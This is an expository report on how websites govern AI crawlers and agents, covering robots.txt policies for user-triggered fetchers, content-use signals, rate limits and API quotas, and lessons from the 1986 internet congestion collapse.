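OpenAI's documentation once listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that sites could control through robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that the company removed that language in December 2025. OpenAI and Perplexity now say that robots.txt may not apply when a bot fetches a page at a user's request, and Google takes much the same position.

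Anthropic promises that its user-triggered fetcher, Claude-User, will also obey robots.txt, so a site that blocks Claude-User keeps its pages out of Claude's answers. Anthropic covers the browsers it hosts for agents, which use the name Claude-Agent, in a separate document, so the promise doesn't by itself apply to a hosted agent that clicks through a site. If a local agent uses the ordinary browser's User-Agent string, the site has no distinct name to put in robots.txt.

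The best argument for OpenAI's position starts from what Koster designed the file to do. It was meant for programs that roam the web on their own schedule, and nobody expects a browser to consult it before opening a link. If a person may read a public page, it seems arbitrary to forbid that person from having software read it aloud, translate it or summarise it. Strict obedience could also shut out users whom the site never meant to exclude, since an owner who wrote a blanket ban years ago was probably thinking of crawlers. How often that would happen is unclear. Liu and colleagues found blanket bans on fewer than 2 percent of consistently popular sites, while Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* counts wildcard blocks on 27.2 percent of 11,100 sites. (Zyte sells web scraping.)

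The case for Anthropic's position is that an AI fetch differs from a browser visit in ways that matter to the site. The assistant may open several pages for one question, and the user may read only the summary, without seeing the advertisements. A site also can't check that a user was involved. Liu and colleagues saw Meta use the same names for training crawls and user-requested fetches, so sites could not have verified that an exemption for users' requests covered only those requests. An owner who writes `User-agent: ChatGPT-User` followed by `Disallow: /` clearly means to block fetches made for ChatGPT users.

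That last point seems decisive for rules that name a fetcher. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for a blanket ban, where the owner's intention is ambiguous. The argument is weaker for an agent that chooses dozens of pages after a single instruction, since the user started the task but didn't select the pages. Operators could accommodate both sides by following rules that name their fetchers and applying the asterisk group only to crawlers. Sites could then clearly refuse fetchers, and old blanket bans wouldn't cut off users by accident.

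### Owners who can't write the rules, and CDNs that enforce them

A crawler can obey robots.txt only if the site owner has written rules for it, and many of the people most worried about AI training have never written any. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75 percent of that group said they would be likely to use it, although 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it. Of the 38 artists who already knew of the file and had personal websites, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how.

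Artists' hosting companies often give them little control over robots.txt. The researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites and found more than 78 percent of them on eight hosting services. Only one service, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and no artist in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a switch to disallow AI crawlers, which 49 of its 293 artists (17 percent) had turned on. A far larger share of artists said they wanted to refuse AI crawlers than actually did so, which suggests that default settings matter more than the details of the file's syntax.

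A CDN or the site's own server can refuse a crawler. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary browser and then under two Anthropic user agents. At least 14 percent of the sites blocked the Anthropic user agents, and only 2 percent of those also restricted them in robots.txt. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the researchers could determine, 5.7 percent had turned on Cloudflare's option to block AI bots, which covered 17 AI user agents. Cloudflare did not publish the list.

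Googlebot serves both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it may vanish from search results. Robots.txt partly solves this problem by letting a site refuse only the training with a rule for `Google-Extended`. No crawler uses that name, but Google applies the rule to how it uses pages that Googlebot has already fetched. PPC Land reports that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare customers who block training also block mixed-purpose crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, unless they opt out. This gives Google a reason to separate its crawlers, but a site that keeps the setting could lose search visitors.

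### Finer wording without enforcement

Google-Extended lets a site talk about use as well as access, and several newer proposals extend that idea. Here are three ways to express roughly the same wish:

```
# Cloudflare's Content Signals
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no

# The IETF's AI Preferences draft
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n

# The shared training opt-out
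User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt, in September 2025. *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (webhosting.today, 2026) explains that the line covers three uses separately: showing a page in search results, reading it to answer a question, and training on it. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a fourth field, `use`, for what a bot may keep afterwards. The value `immediate` permits no storage or reuse, `reference` permits indexing and short excerpts with a link, and `full` permits reproduction. In May 2026 Thunderbit found Cloudflare's template on 4.5 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites whose robots.txt files it could parse. Many of those sites' owners may not have chosen the wording, because Cloudflare can manage the file for them.

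The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to agree on a common vocabulary for AI usage preferences. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how a site would attach a preference, either in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The header is useful for a single picture or article with its own terms. The August 2026 text is still an Internet-Draft, which expires in February 2027. The work will amend RFC 9309 if the IETF approves it, according to an earlier version, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025).

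The third form, a shared signal for AI training preferences, has moved fastest. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour the signal "in the coming months", and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also back it. It works like Google-Extended but for several companies at once, so sites don't have to keep up with new crawler names, at least for those four companies. Search Engine World advises sites to keep their existing GPTBot rule until OpenAI's support begins.

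The companies apply the signal differently. Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini draws on web pages while answering (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). On March 1, 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, so sites that rely on them must switch. Anthropic began recognising the signal on October 30 but gives priority to any rule that names ClaudeBot. A site that already has the rule `User-agent: ClaudeBot` and `Allow: /` would therefore still be open to Anthropic's training crawler after adding the general opt-out.

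None of these lines stops a request. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the shared signal governs the use of content rather than access to it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers still depend on the companies to honour it. Other formats add licence terms and prices. A training preference doesn't help a site that is struggling with load, because a crawler can respect it and still fetch every page for search.

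Preferences about use are also harder to check than a plain Disallow. If a bot fetches a closed page, the request appears in the server's log, but training happens later on the AI company's machines. Cui and colleagues tried to detect it by giving language models one sentence from a restricted site and asking for the next, and got hundreds of close matches. But the prompts for the commercial models listed words that the answer had to contain, which makes a match easier. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer could have obtained the text through a licence or a third party, so even a close match doesn't prove that a particular crawler broke a rule.

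The enforcement that exists comes from companies that control access to sites. Cloudflare says it will revoke the Verified status of bots it catches abusing its content signals, so that many sites block them by default. This is a serious threat to an operator that identifies its bots and wants to keep crawling openly, but it hardly affects one whose fetcher already uses residential IP addresses and a browser's user agent.

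## Can rate limits and API quotas contain many agents at once?

A site can enforce a rate limit whether or not the client cooperates, unlike a line in robots.txt. But a per-client limit doesn't restrict the number of clients, so thousands of agents can stay within their allowances and still overwhelm a server. A site can protect the server by also limiting total requests, but then it has to decide whose requests to refuse. API quotas work better in some settings because the provider issues the key it counts requests against and can revoke it.

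### The token bucket

Engineers often describe a rate limit as a token bucket. For each client, the server keeps an imaginary bucket that starts with *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second unless it is full. Each request uses one token, and a request that arrives when the bucket is empty is over the limit.

In *t* seconds, a client can use the *b* tokens it started with plus at most *rt* new ones, so it can make at most

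*b* + *rt*

requests. The same bound holds for any later period of *t* seconds, because the bucket never holds more than *b* tokens when the period begins. Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, a specification for reserving network capacity, uses this rule to decide which traffic conforms.

With *r* = 1 and *b* = 20, a client can make 20 requests at once and then one a second, so it can make 80 in its first minute although its long-run rate is only 60 a minute. The burst allowance accommodates ordinary browsing, which is uneven. A page may need 15 files immediately, and then no more requests for a minute while the user reads.

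*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, gives three ways to handle traffic over the limit: delay it, drop it, or mark it for lower priority. It also shows how to combine two buckets, a small one that caps the peak rate and a larger one that caps the average. A daily quota needs a short-term cap of this kind, or a client could use all of it in a few seconds.

### Status code 429 and the rate-limit headers

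A server that refuses a request with status code 429 can add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or a time to try again. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, defined the code but let each site decide how to identify users and count requests. According to MDN's *Retry-After*, support for the header is uneven, although Googlebot follows it.

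A client that learns about a limit only by hitting it has already wasted a request. Many sites therefore report the remaining allowance in headers of their own design, but the formats conflict. A reset time may be in seconds, in milliseconds or a full date. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two standard headers. The hotel site might send this reply:

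```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 20
RateLimit-Policy: "pages";q=60;w=60
RateLimit: "pages";r=0;t=20
```

The policy named "pages" allows 60 requests in 60 seconds, and this client has no requests left for the next 20 seconds. The server can also include a partition key, which identifies the allowance that a request counted against. A hosted agent service whose customers have separate allowances at the same site could use the key to slow one customer's agent without slowing the others.

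The proposal is still an Internet-Draft. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, thought the design seemed sound but marked version 10 "Not Ready", mainly because of many smaller problems. Version 11 followed on May 23, 2026, and expires on November 24. Even a finished standard would help only cooperative clients. Polli and colleagues say that the headers don't prevent a client from making requests, and that a server may refuse a client that has allowance left.

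### Five thousand obedient agents

Suppose the hotel site can serve 800 requests a second and limits each client to one request a second with a burst of 20. With a rate of *r* requests a second and a burst of *b*, *N* clients can make *N*(*b* + *rt*) requests in *t* seconds. If 5,000 agents arrive together, they can make 100,000 requests at once and then 5,000 a second. After a minute, they could have sent 400,000 requests without any agent exceeding its limit, and the site could have served only 48,000 of them.

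Real tasks end, which helps a little. If each of the 5,000 agents needs the 40 pages of the earlier hotel search, it sends 20 requests immediately and the other 20 over the next 20 seconds. The site needs 250 seconds to answer all 200,000 requests. If the same searches started at random times over an hour, they would average only 56 requests a second, which the site could easily handle.

The per-client limit therefore protects the site only if the clients don't all come at once. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* makes the same point about network traffic, where the combined burst reaches its full size only if the separate bursts coincide. Wroclawski even allows a network operator to promise more capacity than the network has, if the operator is quite sure that actual use will stay lower. Websites similarly assume that human visitors won't all arrive together. That assumption is probably less safe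 for agents, since many users could schedule theirs for the same moment, such as the start of a ticket sale.

The site could lower each client's limit until 5,000 clients fit within its capacity. Each would get 0.16 requests a second, or one every 6.25 seconds, with almost no room for bursts. But if only ten clients were visiting, they could together make just 1.6 requests a second, and 99.8 percent of the site's capacity would sit idle. A token bucket sets a fixed cap for each client, so one client's unused allowance does not pass to another.

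A better design keeps the generous individual limit and adds a bucket for the whole site that refills at 800 tokens a second. The textbook chapter gives an example in which two senders may send 2 and 3 packets per millisecond but share a limit of 4. When both always have something to send, each gets four-fifths of its own rate. On the hotel site, 5,000 busy agents would each get 0.16 requests a second, but if there were fewer than 800, each could make its full one request a second.

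A shared limit keeps the server running, but it divides capacity among identities, so one party can still crowd out the others by inventing clients (the Sybil problem). If a data collector adds 5,000 invented clients to the 5,000 real ones, it gets half the site's capacity, and each honest agent's rate falls to 0.08 requests a second.

### Which identity should the limit apply to?

A rate limit's key is the identity that the server counts requests against. Every possible key is flawed because someone can obtain more than one and innocent clients may have to share one.

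| Key | How one party gets more allowance | Who may share it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Rents more addresses, for example from a residential proxy | People in one office or on one VPN, and customers of one hosted agent |
| Account | Registers more accounts, or buys or steals established ones | Several agents working for one user, and colleagues with a shared login |
| API key | Creates more keys, if the provider counts each separately | All users of an app that relies on one key |
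| Operator | Moves to a new web address and signing key, or sends unsigned requests | Every customer of the operator |

Rate limits are most convenient to apply by IP address, because every client has one and nobody has to register. But IP addresses are becoming less suitable for this, as Cloudflare expects agent platforms to concentrate more traffic on fewer addresses.

Requiring accounts makes it harder to get around rate limits by opening many of them only if new accounts get low limits. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for Wikimedia's software work, would give temporary accounts, accounts less than seven days old and those with fewer than 1,000 edits about the same limits as anonymous visitors. Established accounts might get 100,000 requests an hour but only 240,000 a day. A scraper would then have to wait and make edits with each account before getting the higher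 limits, but so would an honest newcomer.

With API keys, much depends on what the provider applies each limit to. In its April report, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) described an incident that delayed customers' jobs. Engineers fixed it by switching off a faulty cache of rate limits and using separate credentials for each installation, so that each had its own limit.

An operator's identity is harder to multiply, provided that the operator wants sites to recognise it. Meunier and Major intend sites to use an operator's verified web address as a key for rate limits, much as they use IP addresses today. But if all of an operator's customers share one limit, a single heavy user can crowd out the rest. Suppose the hotel site allows one operator 500 requests a second, and a thousand ordinary customers together need 400. Then another customer starts a bulk collection job that sends 4,500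 requests a second. If the site accepts requests at random until it reaches the limit, it accepts about 10 percent of everyone's. The heavy user gets 459 requests a second, and the thousand ordinary customers get 41 between them.

The site is safe, but one heavy user has cut off service for nearly all the operator's customers. Fair sharing would meet the ordinary customers' 400 requests in full and leave 100 for the heavy user. The operator knows which customer made each request, so it could divide the allowance this way before sending any requests. Alternatively, each user could carry an anonymous credential with a separate allowance.

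Atlassian, which makes workplace software, met this objection when it proposed that all the businesses using an app share one pool of requests. In *2026 point-based rate limits*, a developer called the design a "new marketplace-wide DoS attack surface" (denial of service), since one business's heavy use could cut off the others. Atlassian replied that the system would forgive occasional hourly spikes, that heavy apps could apply for a higher tier, and that locking an app out for an hour would be unacceptable. The exchange took place before enforcement began, so it shows a foreseeable weakness rather than an actual outage.

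tianpan.co's *The rate limit you set for humans* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends a combined key made up of the customer, the type of work (a person, a scheduled job or an agent) and the resource in use. This makes sense for a company that knows its customers and can check what they run. On the open web, a client would have to declare its own type of work, and an agent would have an obvious reason to declare itself a person.

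### Expensive requests, overload and retries

Counting every request equally is also a mistake, because a search for available rooms may take the server far more work than sending a stored page. A token bucket can account for this by deducting more tokens for requests that take more work. Suppose each client has a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 5 a second, and a stored page uses 1 token while a search uses 25. Starting with a full bucket, the client can open 100 pages or run four searches at once, and after that it can run one search every five seconds.

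The resources a request will use are often hard to predict before running it. A server can instead limit how many requests a client has in progress at once. With a limit of 10, a client whose requests each take a tenth of a second can make 100 a second, while one whose requests take two seconds can make only 5. Polli and colleagues' draft supports this kind of limit and limits on the number of bytes sent.

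None of these limits guarantees that total traffic stays within capacity, so a site also needs load shedding, which means refusing some requests from everyone when the server is too busy. The server usually responds with status code 503, "Service Unavailable". The draft adds a standard explanation for a temporary loss of capacity, so that a well-behaved agent can tell it didn't cause the problem.

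Refusing requests also takes work. If refusing a request takes a twentieth as much work as serving one, the hotel's server can serve only about 580 requests a second when 5,000 arrive, because refusals use the rest of its capacity. At 16,000 arrivals a second, refusals would use all of it. Nottingham and Fielding therefore allow a server under heavy load to drop connections without sending a 429. A CDN can also refuse requests before they reach the origin.

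Random refusals are especially disruptive to tasks with several steps. If the server accepts 16 percent of requests and nobody retries, a booking that needs five requests succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. It's much better to admit some visitors for their whole visit and ask the rest to wait. Cloudflare sells a Waiting Room product for expected surges. A site can also shed the least valuable work first, for instance by refusing bulk crawlers while still processing payments. It could reasonably base that choice on a test Cloudflare suggests, which is whether a crawler's load is proportional to the traffic it sends back.

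Retries can prolong an overload beyond the original surge. Suppose 5,000 agents each send one request in the same second. The server answers 800 and tells the other 4,200 to return in 60 seconds. If they all obey exactly, 4,200 requests arrive together a minute later, and the server again refuses most of them. Serving everyone takes seven rounds over six minutes, although the server is busy for only about seven seconds.

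Random delays, which engineers call jitter, are a simple fix for this. If each refused agent waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, about 70 requests arrive each second and all the agents finish within a minute. Polli and colleagues warn about the same effect when quotas reset at a fixed time, such as 18:00 each day. They recommend adding jitter to the waiting time that the server sends, so that clients that follow it return at different times.

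Jitter, which randomizes when clients retry, spreads out a temporary surge but doesn't reduce lasting excess demand. If 1,000 new requests arrive every second at a site that can serve 800, the backlog grows by 200 requests a second even if clients retry at random times. Clients can wait longer after each refusal, but the site can't force them to.

### API quotas and the Wikimedia limits of 2026

An application programming interface (API) lets software request data directly instead of reading it from pages designed for people. A provider that requires an API key can set a total allowance for each key, see who is using it and cancel it after abuse. This gives the provider much more control than limiting an IP address, because a client cannot invent a valid key. The provider must still control how many keys it gives each customer.

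Wikimedia reports that about 33 percent of requests to its APIs at the end of 2025 were automated and came from software that hadn't logged in. In 2026 it introduced new rate limits across its sites to reduce that share and to stop large commercial users from straining its servers. On March 12, Daniel Kinzler announced on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia developers, that the first limits had taken effect for anonymous bots and for browsers without a login.

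Wikimedia's *Rate limits* gives the figures for one API from April 2026. (OAuth, in the last row, is a common system for giving software access to an account.)

| Client | Requests per hour | Requests per second | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 50,000 | 15 | IP address |
| Browser | 50,000 | 50 | IP address or OAuth token |
| Authenticated | 100,000 | 100 | OAuth token or session cookie |

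Under Wikimedia's limits, an authenticated client gets nearly seven times the peak rate of an anonymous one but only twice the hourly total. At full speed, it would use up its hour's allowance in under 17 minutes. Ten anonymous addresses together get 500,000 requests an hour, five times as many as one authenticated client, so anyone who can rent addresses cheaply has little reason to log in. Wikimedia Foundation policy forbids operators from circumventing the limits, but the rule mainly affects operators that Wikimedia can identify.

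The stricter limits also blocked legitimate software. In January 2026, an education tool began receiving 429 responses when its users tried to log in, although its developer reported no significant change in its traffic (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching*, 2026). Wikimedia staff had recently tightened the limits for clients whose User-Agent strings didn't follow their policy, and they traced the problem to the tool's string. The string was easy to correct, but it had caused users who had done nothing wrong to be locked out.

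Most of the public evidence on how developers adapt comes from makers of ordinary tools, though an agent developer has the same options:

- They identify their software properly. Wikimedia Phabricator asks developers to do so in return for higher limits.
- They move closer to the data. Wikimedia exempts tools on its own cloud service for now. In *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a contributor to the data-cleaning program OpenRefine corrected a service's User-Agent string, but expected errors to continue and suggested moving the service to that cloud.
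- They spread requests over time. Rami and Ionut, in *Nakavo*, described a trip-planning app that did this to stay within 5,000 requests an hour, with separate keys for development and live use under one account. They still received 429s before reaching the quota. Wikimedia closed their ticket as invalid, so this is weak evidence of a fault in the limits.
- They cut unnecessary calls or ask for more. GitHub improved its caching after the April incident, and Atlassian told developers of heavy apps to optimise their use and apply for the higher tier.

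Quotas can't prevent overload caused by growth in legitimate use, since each new customer gets a new allowance. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, as coding agents spread, it had decided to prepare for thirty times its current scale. GitHub still had five incidents that degraded its services in August 2026, while use continued to grow. Agents may not have caused all of those incidents, but GitHub still needed more servers even though it could identify its customers and limit their requests.

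API quotas are weakest when the same information is open on ordinary web pages. If a hotel allows 1,000 API searches a day but shows the same prices to any visitor, an agent that has used up its quota can read them on the website. This may put more load on the hotel's servers, because a full page usually takes more work to produce than a short API reply. The hotel could put the prices behind a login, but that would turn away people who only want to compare hotels. If it leaves them open, it must limit visitors by IP address or find some way to distinguish people from software.

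## How did the internet recover from the congestion collapse of 1986, and does the remedy carry over?

The internet recovered from the congestion collapse of 1986 because engineers changed the software on the computers that sent data, so that it slowed down when the network was full. A rate limit, by contrast, is applied by the site that receives the traffic. Agent operators could make their agents slow down when a site is overloaded. This would help keep retries from crippling a busy site, but it would do little about the cost of traffic that a site has the capacity to serve.

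### How early retransmission fed the collapse

Data cross the internet in small units called packets. Most senders use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), under which the receiver acknowledges what arrives. If no acknowledgement comes back before a timer runs out, the sender transmits the packet again. Routers (called gateways in 1986) along the route queue packets while an outgoing line is busy and discard them when memory is full. A sender can't distinguish a lost packet from a late one.

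Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, explained how that ambiguity could ruin a network. John Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had much less spare capacity than the ARPANET, the government-funded network at the core of the early internet. Trouble therefore showed up at Ford first. It developed like this:

1. A sudden load, such as a large file transfer, lengthens the queues, and packets take longer to arrive.
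2. The delay outgrows some senders' timers, so they send second copies of packets that are still waiting in a queue.
3. The copies lengthen the queues further, and more timers run out.
4. The routers' memory fills up and they start discarding packets, which senders must then transmit yet again.

Nagle called the result congestion collapse. Each packet crosses the network several times, and useful throughput falls to a small fraction of normal. Nagle's group pushed its own network into this condition and confirmed that it is stable. The duplicates keep the queues full after the original surge has passed. Adding memory to the routers makes the collapse worse, because longer queues mean longer delays and more duplicates.

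In October 1986, congestion collapse hit the wider internet. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reported that throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32 kilobits a second to 40 bits a second. At the lower speed, a page of 2,000 characters takes nearly seven minutes to send instead of half a second.

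In the revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson and Mike Karels blamed much of the collapse on how programmers had implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves. One example was the timer for resending packets. The standard suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Jacobson estimated that this rule worked on a network at up to 30 percent of capacity. At 75 percent, where the ARPANET was running during a later collapse, he expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen, so senders would keep resending packets that were only delayed.

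### Better timers, slow start and halving

Jacobson based his repair on a rule he called conservation of packets: once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one has left. He then fixed the cases where senders broke this rule.

The new timer tracks how much round-trip times vary as well as their average. If *A* is the running average and *D* the typical deviation from it, the sender waits

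*A* + 2*D*

before resending. With an average of 1 second and a deviation of 0.1, it waits 1.2 seconds. If the deviation grows to 1 second, it waits 3. The old rule gives 2 seconds in both cases, which is needlessly slow in the first and too hasty in the second. If the same packet has to go out again, the sender lengthens the wait exponentially.

Slow start controls how a computer begins a transfer. Previously, a computer on a fast local network could begin with a burst of eight packets at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line ahead. Under slow start, it sends one packet and waits for an acknowledgement. Each acknowledgement lets it have one more packet in transit, so the number in transit doubles every round trip, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

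The last part is congestion avoidance. On most paths, less than 1 percent of packets were lost to damage in transit, so Jacobson could treat a loss as a sign that a queue had overflowed somewhere. After a loss, the sender halves the amount of data it allows in transit. Otherwise it raises that amount by about one packet per round trip. The cut has to be proportional because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and a fixed cut wouldn't keep up.

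Jacobson tested the change with four simultaneous transfers over one 230-kilobit-per-second line. With the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, a quarter of the line's capacity was lost, and one transfer got almost nothing. The new software reduced retransmissions to 89 of 8,281 packets and used the line's full capacity.

### Why two senders end up with equal shares

Under this scheme, the senders' shares tend to even out, even though no sender knows how many others there are or how fast they are sending. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) proved this for a simplified network in which every sender gets the same signal at the same moment, either "overloaded" or "not overloaded".

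Suppose two senders share a line that carries 100 packets a second. Sender A starts at 10 and B at 70. Each adds 1 packet a second per round, and both halve their rates when the total reaches 100. After ten rounds they are at 20 and 80, and they halve their rates for the first time.

| Cut | A and B before | A and B after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 80 | 10 and 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 and 65 | 17.5 and 32.5 | 15 |
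| 3 | 42.5 and 57.5 | 21.25 and 28.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 46.25 and 53.75 | 23.125 and 26.875 | 3.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates halves the gap. The rates soon rise and fall together between about 25 and 50, without settling at a fixed value.

If both senders instead added and subtracted fixed amounts, the gap between their rates would stay at 60. If they multiplied their rates both to raise and to lower them, B would always have seven times as much as A. Chiu and Jain showed that, among simple linear rules, additive increase with multiplicative decrease reaches equal shares fastest.

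Real networks share capacity less evenly. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call the assumption of uniform signals unrealistic. In Jacobson's test, two transfers got 8 kilobytes a second while the other two got 4.5. Connections with short round trips also speed up more quickly than those with long ones. It is therefore reasonable to claim only that similar connections get roughly equal shares.

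### Why people installed it

Jacobson's remedies, slow start and congestion avoidance, took about three lines of code each and needed no new routers. Routers already dropped packets when they were full, so senders on every network could treat a lost packet as a signal of congestion. A rival scheme from Digital Equipment Corporation, where Chiu and Jain worked, marked packets with a congestion bit, which meant modifying every existing router.

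The remedy also reached many machines through one piece of software, the TCP in Berkeley Unix. In 1988 few implementations had to change, and the people responsible for them mostly knew one another. The standard for internet hosts later required slow start and congestion avoidance, according to the LBL Network Research Group.

The people who installed the fixes also benefited directly. In one of Jacobson's traces, a sender without slow start wasted so much on retransmissions that it achieved 7 kilobytes a second on a line that could carry 20. With slow start it achieved 16, including the two seconds it took to get up to speed. The benefit to the sender is clearest for slow start and the better timers. But a sender that refuses to halve its sending window after packet loss, while everybody else does so, can end up with more than its share.

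### Senders that don't slow down

Nagle had already encountered a sender that ignored signals to slow down. In late 1983, a faulty computer on the ARPANET began resending one packet as fast as the network would accept it. Ford's gateway sent it a stream of Source Quench messages, the standard signal to slow down, but the computer kept resending the packet for several hours until it crashed. During that time, Ford was effectively cut off from the ARPANET.

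By the late 1990s, the worry was about software that by design didn't slow down when the network was congested, such as video and audio streams that didn't use TCP. In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall (1999) called these streams unresponsive flows, where a flow is a stream of packets between two programs. When an unresponsive flow competes with TCP connections, they slow down and it takes the bandwidth they give up.

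The waste can be worse than the unfairness. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) reports a simulation in which three TCP connections shared a line with one unresponsive stream, whose packets then had to cross a much narrower line to reach their destination. As the stream's sending rate rose from 0.7 to 131.5 percent of the shared line's capacity, total useful delivery fell from 99.2 to 10.7 percent of that capacity. The stream's own useful delivery never exceeded 8.4 percent. The rest of its packets displaced other data on the shared line and were then discarded at the narrower one.

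Routers can limit the damage from senders that don't back off by giving each flow an equal turn. In Floyd and Fall's simulations this worked well against one such flow. With three, useful delivery at high load still fell to 35 percent of the maximum, and a large number of small flows could cause a collapse however the router shared out turns. Floyd and Fall therefore wanted routers to penalise senders that don't cooperate. One test they suggested was to flag a heavy flow if its losses more than quadruple and its rate stays above 90 percent of its earlier level. They doubted that goodwill would be enough, because the internet was no longer a small community and its design sometimes rewarded people for not backing off.

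### Nine connections against one

A sender can follow every rule of TCP and still take far more than its share of a line by opening more connections. If the line divides its capacity equally among connections, a sender with *k* connections competing against a sender with one gets *k*/(*k* + 1) of the capacity, so nine connections against one get 90 percent. A sender with more connections also recovers faster from congestion. Floyd and Fall point out that one lost packet halves the rate of only one connection, so a sender with ten loses 5 percent of its total rate instead of the 50 percent it would lose with one.

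In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Briscoe argued that this makes equal rates per connection worthless as a standard of fairness. People, companies and institutions can have a claim to a fair share, but a connection is only a transfer between two programs. Briscoe compared this standard to calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets or how often. The sharing rule also ignores past use, so someone who has been downloading all day is treated the same as someone who has just arrived.

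A router also can't easily detect the cheating, because it has no information about which connections belong together. Briscoe describes three pairs of computers that relay parts of each other's traffic, so that three transfers appear as nine. One honest pair sharing the line with them would get a tenth of it, and each of the others three tenths. A mailing-list post by Briscoe (2007), *opening multiple TCP connections getting popular*, described a product already on sale that opened ten connections to speed up video downloads. Its makers were offering it to internet providers, whose customers would have ended up competing harder with one another for the same capacity.

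Briscoe proposes instead to hold each party responsible for the congestion it causes, over all its connections and over time. Suppose one user sends 200 kilobits a second and another sends 300 into a line that carries 450. The line must discard 10 percent of the traffic, so in half a second the first user is responsible for 10 kilobits of excess and the second for 15. Splitting the traffic into more connections doesn't change either figure. The provider could enforce a congestion allowance where the customer's line joins the network, because it can identify the customer there.

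A reply published under the heading of the Network Working Group defended rough equality between flows as still an appropriate goal for ordinary traffic, though not the only possible one. That is reasonable when most people use similar software and nobody is trying to gain an advantage, but once somebody is, Briscoe's objection seems hard to answer. Fairness between people, however, requires knowing who the people are. Sergey Gorinsky, quoted by Wroclawski (2007) in *why fair sharing*, agreed that fairness should apply to the humans behind the traffic and added that this would require "a very different network architecture".

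The web tried a simpler fix by asking browsers to limit their own connections. The 1999 version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, set a guideline that a client with a single user should keep no more than two connections open to any server. Minshall (2002), in *Number of persistent connections per HTTP server*, thought that most browsers had always used four. An IETF working group later noted that browsers were allowing more connections to take advantage of faster lines. Nottingham (2008) opened a discussion of the limit on the group's mailing list. Nottingham's replacement text, circulated in late 2009, asked clients to limit their connections but gave no number, because a fixed ceiling had proved impractical for many applications. The revised standard, *HTTP/1.1 Message Syntax and Routing* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), also gave no number. Browsers still limit connections,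 as Aalto University's *Some HTTP limitations* notes, but each maker now chooses the figure.

### What agents could borrow

An overloaded website can collapse much as the network did. A 1999 talk, *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet*, compared needless retransmission to people pressing "Reload" in their browsers, and an agent can keep reloading a page indefinitely.

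Suppose the hotel site can serve 800 requests a second and 700 new ones arrive each second, but a brief surge has left 12,000 in its queue. A new request then waits 15 seconds, and the agents give up after 10 and try again. If the server answers in order and doesn't discard abandoned requests, it works at full capacity but finishes every page too late. Each new task now produces at least two requests, so arrivals rise to 1,400 a second or more. The queue keeps growing, even though the server could handle the new tasks if each sent only one request.

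Longer waits between retries, as in TCP, would reduce duplicates. They wouldn't end this collapse, because every newly started agent would still send a first request and, ten seconds later, a second. To end it, the site also has to discard requests that have waited too long. TCP's approach was easier to apply to long file transfers, where a sender could adjust after one loss for the rest of the transfer. Many agents visit a site only briefly, so they have less opportunity to adjust.

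The operator of a hosted agent service is better placed, because it sees the replies that all its agents receive. Floyd described a component called a congestion manager, which lets several connections to the same destination share information about the path. Similarly, when a few of an operator's agents get status code 429 or 503 from the hotel, the operator could hold back the others before they send anything. Local agents would first have to report to a common service.

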